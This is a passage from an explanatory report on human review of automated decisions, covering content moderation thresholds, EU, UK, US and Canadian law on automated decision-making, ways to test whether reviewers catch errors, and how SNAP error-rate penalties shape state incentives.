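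Williamson adds that any loss of skill from automation could also affect classrooms, because many examiners are teachers who use what they learn from marking in their teaching.

### Content moderation on private platforms

Social media platforms use the same method on a much larger scale. They are private companies and, unlike a benefits agency, have not promised their users an official's judgement. They face commercial pressure to cut reviewers, from costs, advertisers and competitors. But public law regulates them, and people who lose an account or a video can lose customers or an audience.

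A moderation system usually has two thresholds. Software scores how likely each post is to break the rules, removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human moderators. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.95, leaves up those below 0.60, and has 50,000 posts fall in between one day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours, or 56 moderators working seven and a half hours each.

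The company can save wages by narrowing that band from either end. If 30,000 of the posts score between 0.60 and 0.80, raising the lower threshold to 0.80 cuts the number of moderators needed to 23, but those 30,000 posts stay online without a moderator reading them, so users see more harmful posts. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.80 instead cuts the number needed to 34, but the software takes down the other 20,000 posts without a moderator reading them, so it removes more legitimate posts.

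In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would require much higher confidence before its software took a post down, and that for less serious violations it would wait for a user to report the post. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. He presented the change as a way to protect free expression, not to save money, and said Meta had added staff to handle appeals. The change should reduce wrongful removals, but it relies on the people who see less serious abuse to report it, and a target of harassment may not want to.

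Later that spring, Telus, a contractor that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, cut about 2,000 jobs. Meta said it was moving the work to other sites.

In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of moderation and safety jobs in Britain at risk and planned to move work to other European offices. The company said it was reorganising to concentrate its operations in fewer places and make use of better technology. It also said that automation already identified and took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. That percentage does not measure how well the software moderates. A platform could raise it by automatically removing more posts that break no rules, or by employing fewer people to find the violations that software misses.

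Automated moderation has advantages. Software can act before a person has opened a video of a killing, which can reach a huge audience within minutes, and it can recognise a known image of child abuse without anyone looking at it again. It also applies the same settings to every post, whereas moderators on different shifts may disagree. The work can also injure moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52m to American moderators who said that viewing such material had damaged their mental health. Removing the most obvious violations automatically spares moderators some of the worst images. But the remaining posts depend on context, such as a slur that a group uses about itself, or footage of an atrocity that a witness has posted as evidence. A company that has cut its moderators by the same proportion as their queue may have too few people with the time or knowledge of the language to judge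 these posts.

### The European Union's rule on complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and to say whether they used automated means. All but small companies must also run a free complaints system, open for at least six months after the decision. Someone who reported a post can also use it if the platform decided to leave the post up.

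Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Software may make the first decision alone and help with the complaint, but it can't decide the complaint alone. This is a stronger guarantee than many benefit claimants have, though, as with the Dutch speeding fines, it depends on someone objecting. The article doesn't specify how long a person must spend on a complaint, or whether one supervisor may approve a thousand at once. A company could therefore comply with its wording while doing almost no real review.

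The Act also requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation, including indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. This breakdown matters to users in Malta or Estonia because a company-wide total doesn't show whether a language has very few moderators.

A company's published error rate can be far too low if it counts only the mistakes that were corrected after a complaint. Suppose software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the people wrongly affected complain and staff correct 80% of those mistakes, the platform restores 4,000 posts. Reporting restored posts as a share of removals gives an error rate of 0.4%, but the true rate is 10%. Making complaints harder to file would lower the published figure further. Checking a random sample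 of all removals, including uncontested ones, would give a more accurate rate.

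## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Lawmakers have written many tests of whether a person's part in a decision counts, and most concern the reviewer's authority and training. None of the tests below sets a number of reviewers, a time per case or a budget, and the Digital Services Act doesn't fix how long a person must spend on a complaint. Some of the tests barely apply to fixed-rule software, the kind used in most of the benefit cases so far.

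### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone income support clearly qualifies. There are exceptions if the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need the third exception.

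Under this wording, an agency can avoid Article 22 by having a person take part, so regulators have had to define what counts as taking part. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, rule out fabricated involvement and a "token gesture". The Dutch regulator adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to weigh information the algorithm didn't use. The Dutch student-grant clerks who only pressed a button would fail that test. Jonas would probably fail it too if his screen showed only "Income over limit. Confirm refusal?"

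The regulator also warns that an organisation's interest in cheaper decisions can interfere with meaningful review. It lists workload among the things an organisation should design for, and it has said time pressure on the employee can affect the outcome, according to Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*. But this is guidance, and it sets no minimum time for a review.

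On its text alone, Article 22 gives someone refused a public benefit a weaker right to human intervention than someone refused a loan. It spells out the rights to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract. Where a law authorises the automation, lawmakers choose the safeguards. Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, says human intervention should be available in every case, but recitals only guide interpretation.

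### Scores that others rely on

SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how the scoring worked, but kept the details secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The German court hearing her case saw that if only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that it was, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate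 Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

Article 22 could therefore apply to the score even if somebody at the bank approved each refusal. Many public agencies work the same way, with one body's software producing a score or flag that another body's staff act on.

The ruling's reach is less clear. It concerned separate organisations and a gap between them, whereas Marta's agency both runs the software and signs the letter. Courts would also have to decide what counts as strong reliance, since a low override rate isn't conclusive.

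The ruling led Dutch finance ministers to doubt whether the tax office's profiling was lawful. They asked the state's lawyer and then the regulator for advice on software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for checking. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Choosing whose claim to check can delay someone's money, even though it may look like a preparatory step.

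Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because software had suspended or removed drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber is appealing and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

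Uber is a company rather than a public service, and the regulator's case was relatively simple because it found a "complete absence of human intervention", as the French regulator CNIL puts it in *Automated decisions*. It is harder to show that a person took part but didn't do enough. An Amsterdam appeal court reached that conclusion in 2023, in an earlier case that drivers brought against Uber. It found that staff played little more than a symbolic role in some dismissals, partly because Uber hadn't shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge. An agency whose reviewers have a minute per case could face the same question about whether their role is more than symbolic.

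Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states later left the change out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already made such a change with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation may make most such decisions, but it must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information face tighter limits, which matter for disability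 benefits. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but a minister can declare whether a given kind of involvement counts, with Parliament's approval. A minister could use that power to require a minimum time per case or to accept a quick look as enough.

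For now, the most detailed test is in the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, be trained to understand the system and its limits, and take account of the relevant data. The review has to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks don't make the unchecked decisions human, and neither does human involvement in designing the software or entering the data. Regulations have required the ICO since May 2026 to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

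Meeting the requirements on the list takes time, although the list doesn't mention it. If Jonas signs 400 refusals a day and a check takes ten minutes, he can check only 45 of them in a 7.5-hour day. Under the ICO's test, the other 355 look solely automated, even though he signed them.

The agency can then accept that those decisions are automated and offer review to anyone who asks, instead of hiring eight more people like Jonas. In the earlier example, ten-minute reviews of all 100,000 decisions cost $1.5m. If 1% of people ask for a review afterwards, the cost falls to $15,000.

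An agency that admits software made the decision, explains it properly and answers challenges may treat people better than one that uses an official's signature to hide the software's role. But the saving comes from the 99% who don't challenge the decision, and some of them will have been wrongly refused. Those who do challenge it may have to wait. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives an organisation up to a month to respond, and two more if the request is complex, by which time Marta may owe three months' rent.

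The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so if Jonas's involvement counts as meaningful, Marta loses her specific right under this law to an explanation and to human intervention. She keeps any ordinary right of appeal. An agency therefore has a reason to describe superficial review as meaningful, and organisations already apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026).

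Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that older public law can fill this gap. In a 1976 case, a British education minister had ordered Tameside council to abandon its plan to keep selective grammar schools. He doubted that the council could choose the pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether it could manage without them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed for the decision. Huq would extend this duty to software, so that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case.

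This would give agencies a legal reason to test their systems. But judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought an agency's inquiries sufficient, which is hard to prove. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because the more an official depends on a system, the more irrational it becomes to know nothing about it.

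The ICO's draft may also exclude some fixed-rule software. It defines a decision as something that involves evaluating personal information, "not just applying a rule that a human has already set", and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. The rule "refuse if monthly income is above the limit" looks similar. But the draft does count automated assessment of benefit entitlement as a decision when it uses profiling, meaning software that predicts or evaluates something about a person. Robodebt's method of dividing a year's income by 26 falls somewhere in between, because a claimant could argue that the averaging evaluates her data and an agency could call it arithmetic.

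### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that helps public authorities grant, cut or reclaim benefits and software that marks students' work. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Australia's ban on changing a home support level would fit badly with these requirements if Australia had such a law and the aged care tool counted as AI.

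Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A court could read "support" to include enough time. But the article also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight, which makes it harder to argue that an agency has to hire anyone.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An agency that chooses a system in December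 2026 therefore has a year to prepare, but it could also spend that year saving money by cutting reviewers it may later need.

Once the duties apply, they will not cover most of the systems that caused the harm described in earlier sections, because the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS would probably have fallen outside the Act.

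### The United States, Canada and Australia

In the United States, the White House's budget office set the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, including access to important government services. As in the SCHUFA ruling, the test is how much weight the output carries. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who use them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision should have a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Under the 2024 memorandum that this one replaced, agencies were also expected to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable.

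Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, in writing, if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. An agency that has lost much of its staff could sincerely claim such an obstruction, since checking software would take people off urgent work. It must then publish a summary of the waiver, so outsiders can at least know about it.

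Caputo (2026) reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and called 445 of them high-impact. Caputo also notes that the government was cutting its expert workforce over the same period, though the memorandum doesn't connect the two.

It also doesn't bind the states, which run much of the American benefits system. In 2016 Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, had her home care cut from eight hours a day to five after a nurse entered her answers into a computer. Dobbs told the news site Context that the nurse had no say in the number of hours.

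Federal law requires state employees who work under a merit system to decide who qualifies for food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, whatever software they use. In a merit system, the state hires and promotes people for their ability and shields them from political pressure. The law also gives these employees some job security, which should make it easier for them to disagree with a computer or a supervisor.

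Indiana's experience shows the limits of the federal rule that public employees must make final eligibility decisions. In 2006 the state signed a contract worth more than $1bn with IBM and its partners to automate and privatise the handling of applications for food aid, health cover and cash help. About 1,500 state workers moved to a contractor. Public employees still made the final decisions, but they no longer handled a family's case from start to finish. In her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports that the state refused more than a million applications in about three years, 54% more than in the three years before. Many of the refusals were for "failure to cooperate", which could mean one missing document. Merit-system employees could judge only the files that reached them, and the people who used to help applicants complete those files had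 gone. The governor cancelled the contract in 2009.

New York State came closest to protecting the staff themselves. In 2024 its legislature passed the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government). As passed, the act barred state agencies from automating decisions on public assistance without continuing human review by trained people with the authority to approve, deny or change a result. It also prohibited automation that would cause state employees to lose their jobs or hours, or that would take over their existing duties. An agency therefore couldn't save money by dismissing the caseworkers whose review the law required.

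Protecting current employees doesn't stop an agency from leaving a job empty when someone retires, or from doubling the cases each person handles. A ban on transferring duties could also keep staff doing tedious work that software does well. Lawmakers amended the Act in early 2025, turning much of it towards public disclosure and an inventory of AI systems while keeping protections for employees. The 2024 text shows what a legislature can write, but it is a weaker guide to what a New York claimant can rely on now.

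Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the required human involvement on a system's impact. It covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, including those with fixed rules. Departments answer a questionnaire that produces an impact score, which places the system in one of four levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

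A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, such as consultation and testing for bias, gets a 15% reduction in its score. A system that scores 58% is in the third level, but the reduction brings it to about 49%, which is in the second, where the department no longer needs a person to decide. That is reasonable if the safeguards cut the risk by at least as much as the score. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself and also pays the reviewers.

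Because so many benefit systems use fixed rules, what a law covers matters as much as how strictly it words the test:

| Rule | Covers fixed-rule software? | When software may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | With consent, for a contract, or if a law authorises it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Unclear for simple preset rules | In most cases, with a right of challenge |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mostly not | Sets no general limit, but high-risk systems need overseers |
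| US memorandum M-25-21 | Mostly not | Sets no general limit, but high-impact systems need oversight |
| US food assistance rule | Yes | Not on who qualifies |
| Canada's directive | Yes | At the two lower impact levels |

Australia has no general rule yet. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. Until Parliament passes one, each programme has its own law. For example, the amended jobseeker law left room for an official's judgement, but the aged care rules remove it.

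### The argument that these rules do harm

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found three main approaches. Some policies ban or restrict decisions that software makes alone, some say that officials must keep their discretion, and others require the human's part to be meaningful.

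Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, as experiments like his own suggest. A rule against solely automated decisions changes little if the official nearly always agrees with the system's output, and telling officials that they may disagree doesn't teach them when to. Requiring meaningful review may not solve this, because Green found little evidence that the usual remedies, such as training and explanations of the output, make people good at reviewing.

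His second objection is that requiring oversight that doesn't work can make things worse, because it gives an agency a reason to use a system it would otherwise have trouble defending. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a secret commercial risk score at sentencing, on the understanding that they would weigh it with other evidence. The judge's role made the tool acceptable, although nobody had shown that judges could spot its errors. The requirement also lets the vendor and the agency's managers shift responsibility for a wrong decision by saying that the software only advised and an official decided.

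In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that height had to take over within seconds. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the design that had left them unprepared.

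Jonas is similarly exposed. He signs 400 refusals a day, and if a newspaper reports that one of them led to an eviction, the file will show his name but not that of the manager who set the quota. The evidence that staff are blamed in this way is weaker for benefits offices than for aviation, though. Official inquiries into Robodebt and Australia's jobseeker penalties blamed ministers, senior officials and departments, not the staff who handled the cases. There is better evidence that staff fear blame beforehand, as with the Polish clerks who worried about their supervisors.

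Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their planned oversight will work, before the public reviews the plan. Under his proposal, an agency that couldn't do this would have to go without the algorithm rather than let it decide alone. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also ask agencies to consider first whether an algorithm is appropriate. They are more hopeful about what human review adds, and they cite Green's paper for the claim that review improves results, which is a generous reading.

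### The case for a human decision

Some legal scholars defend a right to a human decision for reasons that Green's evidence doesn't address. Reuben Binns appeals to individual justice, the idea that an official should judge each case on its own merits. A person can see when the software's categories don't fit a case, as with Marta's overdue wages. Binns's argument holds even if people are no more accurate than software on average, as long as they can notice such exceptions. That takes time, so his argument supports funding reviewers much better than it supports merely requiring a person to sign the decision.

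Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A juror could one day stand trial, and Jonas could lose his job and claim the benefit he administers, but software could never be in either position. Their argument applies even if the software makes fewer mistakes. They mainly discuss criminal trials, though, and the argument seems weaker for a routine payment, because few pensioners would want to wait longer for a heating supplement so that a fellow citizen could approve it.

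Aziz Huq, an American law professor (not the Huq who wrote about Tameside), rejects the right. He thinks people would gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that is accurate and free of unlawful bias. If software wrongly refused 1 claim in 1,000 and a tired official wrongly refused 1 in 50, Marta would be sensible to choose the software. Few agencies have published the error rates needed for that comparison.

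Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban instead emphasize the ability to contest a decision. People need to be able to challenge the result, give their side and get an answer from someone who can change it. This comes close to what the British law now offers, and Green's criticism would apply to it less than to routine sign-off, because the claimant gives the reviewer something new, such as a payslip. It doesn't help people who never challenge a decision. A law could require an official to contact them before an adverse decision takes effect, but none of the general rules above does so, and the agency would have to pay for the calls.

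## How to test whether reviewers catch errors

An agency can give its reviewers authority and training, as most of these laws require, and still not know whether they catch errors. Marta's agency doesn't know, because its 0.4% override rate could mean that the software errs in 4% of cases and reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, or that it errs in 0.4% of cases and reviewers catch every error.

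The agency can test whether reviewers catch errors by re-examining some decisions they accepted, adding cases with known errors to their queue, or having a second official decide some cases without seeing the software's answer. These tests work the same way for fixed-rule software and learned models.

### Re-examining accepted decisions

Reviewers accepted 99,600 of the year's 100,000 decisions. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 of them at random and checks each one properly. With the bad system, 3,600 wrongful refusals remain among the accepted decisions, so the auditor will find about 36. The number will vary by chance, but 95 audits in 100 would find between roughly 24 and 48. With the good system and its perfect reviewers, the auditor will find none.

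Wrong decisions may remain even if an audit finds none. If there were 300, an audit of this size would miss all of them about one time in 20.

The audit also gives an estimate of the catch rate. If 36 errors in 1,000 files imply about 3,600 missed errors, and reviewers corrected 400, they caught about 10% of all errors. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 8% and 14%. This assumes that all 400 corrections were right, so the auditor should check some of those too.

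The audit would cost $90,000 in staff time at an hour a file, compared with the $300,000 the agency spends on its two-minute reviews. The agency could spend much less by sampling only refusals, because all the errors in this example are in refusals. If a fifth of its decisions are refusals, 200 accepted refusals would contain about as many errors as 1,000 accepted decisions of all kinds.

The auditor has to check cases more thoroughly than the reviewers did. An auditor who spends ten minutes on each file and catches half of the 36 errors would report 18, and the agency would think its service makes half as many errors as it does. Rereading the tax record won't reveal Marta's overdue wages, so the auditor has to ask her or her employer.

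Managers may not want a report showing 3,600 wrongful refusals. To give agencies a reason to look for errors, Caputo suggests that American courts defer to those that audit their AI tools against set standards.

### Planting known errors

Seeded test cases measure the catch rate directly, even when the software rarely fails. An audit of a very accurate system may find no errors to learn from, but 100 seeded cases give reviewers 100 errors to catch.

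If reviewers catch 50 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Halving that margin takes 400 seeded errors. A single reviewer usually sees too few for a precise estimate. Jonas caught 8 of 20, which suggested a catch rate of 40%, but his true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 61%. An agency can judge an office this way in a few months, but it would need years to judge Jonas fairly.

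Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make these test cases. An agency can alter a correct output, which is easy to do in bulk, but the error may not look like one the system would make. It can also reuse real errors that someone corrected in the past, which look natural.

But past errors are the ones somebody noticed. Reviewers will probably catch them more often than errors nobody has spotted yet, so the measured catch rate will be too high. Random re-examination can supply harder cases, because it finds errors that reviewers have already missed.

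A reviewer who overrode every decision would score 100%. The agency therefore also has to count how many correct decisions its reviewers change.

### Deciding some cases without the machine

Neither test shows how much the software's result influences reviewers. To measure that, a second official can decide the same case from the documents, without seeing the software's result or the first reviewer's decision.

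Suppose reviewers agree with the software in 99.6% of cases, but officials who can't see its answer agree with it in only 93%. Some of that gap is ordinary disagreement between officials, so the agency also has two officials decide the same cases separately, and finds that they agree 95% of the time. Because the reviewers agree with the software more often than two independent officials agree with each other, the reviewers are probably taking their answers from it.

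The software's influence on officials isn't always bad, because a correct answer on the screen can keep a tired official from making a mistake. In this example, the independent officials and the software disagree on 70 of every 1,000 cases, and someone has to work out which was right in each case.

A blind decision takes as long as deciding the whole case by hand, so an agency could make only a few hundred a year. Officials already decide some claims by hand to keep up their skills, and the agency could use those for the test.

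### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues use seeded cases to avoid the rising cost of paying for accuracy. Each case has a probability ρ of being a seeded test, which they call a sentinel task, and reviewers earn a bonus b for each seeded error they catch.

The reviewer chooses an effort e without knowing which cases are seeded. With the same simple functions as before, a reviewer who doesn't mind risk expects to gain ρ × b × e − e²/2 from a case, which is highest when e = ρ × b. If 5% of cases are seeded (ρ = 0.05) and the bonus b is 10, effort is 0.5. The software's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so effort is 0.5 whether it errs in 4% of cases or 0.4%.

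The average bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 a case. If we again value the reviewer's tedium at $1 for an effort of 0.5, that bonus is $2 a case, or $200,000 for 100,000 decisions, compared with the $10m to $100m that flat rewards for accuracy required. The agency would also spend $75,000 to prepare about 5,000 seeded files and pay reviewers to read them, at $15 each.

Seeding 1% of cases with a bonus of 50 produces the same effort at the same average cost, but the bonuses are rarer and larger, so reviewers who dislike risk would value them less and try less hard.

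The result assumes that reviewers work out what benefits them and act on it, know the rules and can't recognise the tests. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with simulated reviewers, the scheme estimated a statistic as precisely as other methods for roughly 70% to 80% less money.

A bonus of 10 here means paying an official $80 for each planted error he catches, which few public agencies would do. Planting errors may still work without money. Jonas's effort fell to 0.05 with the more accurate software because he had so few errors to find. If 5% of his files contained planted errors, and catching one pleased him as much as catching a real error, his effort would rise to about 0.67. It probably wouldn't please him as much, since no claimant gains from it, and he would have to be told each time he caught one.

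### What airports have learned from planted threats

Most airports worldwide already test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which X-ray machines occasionally add a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger) describes machines that immediately tell screeners whether they found or missed the projected item, and also when they raise an alarm over a bag that had none. Screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would, which should make them less likely to stop expecting one.

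Screeners sometimes recognise the fake threats used to test them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied 600 projected images from a large European airport, of which about one in six looked artificial. In one, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. In others, the threat lay at an odd angle while everything else lined up with the tray. When 83 professional screeners searched the images, odd angles made threats easier to find, but seeming to pass through another object had no clear effect.

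Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate on these tests would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so the fakes made screeners look only slightly better than they were. The estimate comes from a simulated task in which a quarter of the images contained a threat, so it may not hold exactly in a real security lane.

Reviewers could recognize seeded benefit files by similar giveaways, such as the same invented employer or claimants with no earlier records. Yin and colleagues argue that this matters less where mistakes are hard to spot but easy to fix. If Jonas has to compare the payslip with the tax record to discover that a file is a test, he has already done the check.

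Seeded cases also take reviewers' time from real claimants. If 5% of files were seeded, about two of the 45 that Jonas can check properly in a day would be tests. Planting errors in live claims would be worse, because if Jonas missed one, someone would have to stop the wrong letter before it went out. Using invented people or closed files avoids this problem.

Staff may see the tests as traps. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) evaluated its officers on the projected images they detected and tailored their training to the results, according to TSA's *Covert Testing*, a page archived in 2012. In a benefits office, the results seem better used for training than for discipline, because each reviewer would see too few tests for a fair score. Reviewers who feared a bad score might also override decisions on mere suspicion. An agency can tell staff that tests exist, roughly how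 many there are and what happens to the results, without identifying the test files.

Someone also has to collect and use the test results. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that airports had not been sending the TSA's national database all the results that TSA policy required, partly because of incompatible software.

### Food assistance in the United States

The federal government and the states already re-examine random samples of cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). They check whether each household received the right amount, whatever mix of staff and software decided it, so the results measure the accuracy of the whole process rather than of the reviewers alone.

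Each month, state administrators draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors recheck each file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Reporting System* (2023) requires auditors to have no prior knowledge of the case and generally bars local office staff from doing these audits. Federal staff then re-review about a third of the sample.

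Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, report that SNAP reviews covered 45,467 cases out of 22.2 million households in fiscal year 2023. Each review takes around nine hours. They estimate the total cost at about $100m a year, roughly a tenth of 1% of the benefits paid. A check thorough enough to find what caseworkers missed therefore costs a lot per case but little relative to the programme's spending.

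The payment error rate is based on the auditors' findings. It is the sum of all overpayments and underpayments divided by the total benefits paid, excluding differences of up to $58 a month for households that qualify. USDA (2026), the agriculture department, announced a national rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. Overpayments made up 9.28 points of that and underpayments 1.33, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*.

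This rate leaves out people whom a state wrongly refuses. A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households whose benefits the state denied, stopped or suspended. It was 43.81% nationally in 2024. Under the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's definition, it counts procedural faults, such as a late notice or one without the required wording, as well as wrong decisions. A household can get a faulty notice about a correct decision, so FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger campaign group, overstates the number of wrongful denials by counting every such error as one.

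The measure also misses applicants who can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, because, as FRAC points out, the state records their denials as proper. So the 43.81% doesn't show how many eligible people went without food assistance. The true share could be well below that figure, or it could include people the measure never counted.

### Which errors the 2025 law makes expensive

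The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under a law passed in July 2025, a state whose payment error rate is at least 6% will pay part of that cost, in most cases from October 2027. The state's share is 5% for an error rate between 6% and 8%, 10% for a rate between 8% and 10%, and 15% for a higher rate. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, calculates that a 15% share would cost Arizona $293m a year. States face no similar charge based on the wrongful denial measure, and Congress ended bonuses for good performance on it in 2018.

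Suppose a state has paid out $10,000 in a month, $1,000 of it in error, so its error rate is 10%. It then decides one more case, for a household that is due $300, except in the last row.

| What the state does | Payment error rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pays $350 | 9.66% |
| Pays the correct $300 | 9.71% |
| Wrongly refuses | 10.00% |
| Pays $400 | 10.58% |
| Pays $200 | 10.78% |
| Pays $300 to a household that doesn't qualify | 12.62% |

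Paying someone who doesn't qualify raises the error rate the most. An underpayment raises it slightly more than an equal overpayment because it also shrinks the total that the state divides by. Paying $50 too much doesn't count as an error and even lowers the rate slightly. A wrongful refusal doesn't change the rate.

Corinth, who works at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, uses the same formula to argue that critics go too far when they say the law simply rewards refusals. Paying a household correctly lowers a state's error rate, so the state gains by enrolling people whose circumstances it can establish reliably. Enrolling a household lowers the rate if its expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate.

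That rule works against people like Marta, though. A cleaner whose shifts change every week might be due $300, and the state might expect to get her benefit wrong by $60 on average. That is 20% of her benefit, twice the state's error rate, so enrolling her would raise the rate to about 10.3%. Refusing her would not raise it. Once a state pays a share of all benefits, it also saves money on every household it doesn't enrol.

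It's harder to show that states have acted on this. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and Arizona lost half of its caseload, but the same law also tightened work requirements and barred some refugees. Corinth compared states with stronger and weaker reasons to cut their error rates in the law's first years, and found no link between the strength of those reasons and how far caseloads fell. Corinth accepts that this doesn't rule out an effect common to every state.

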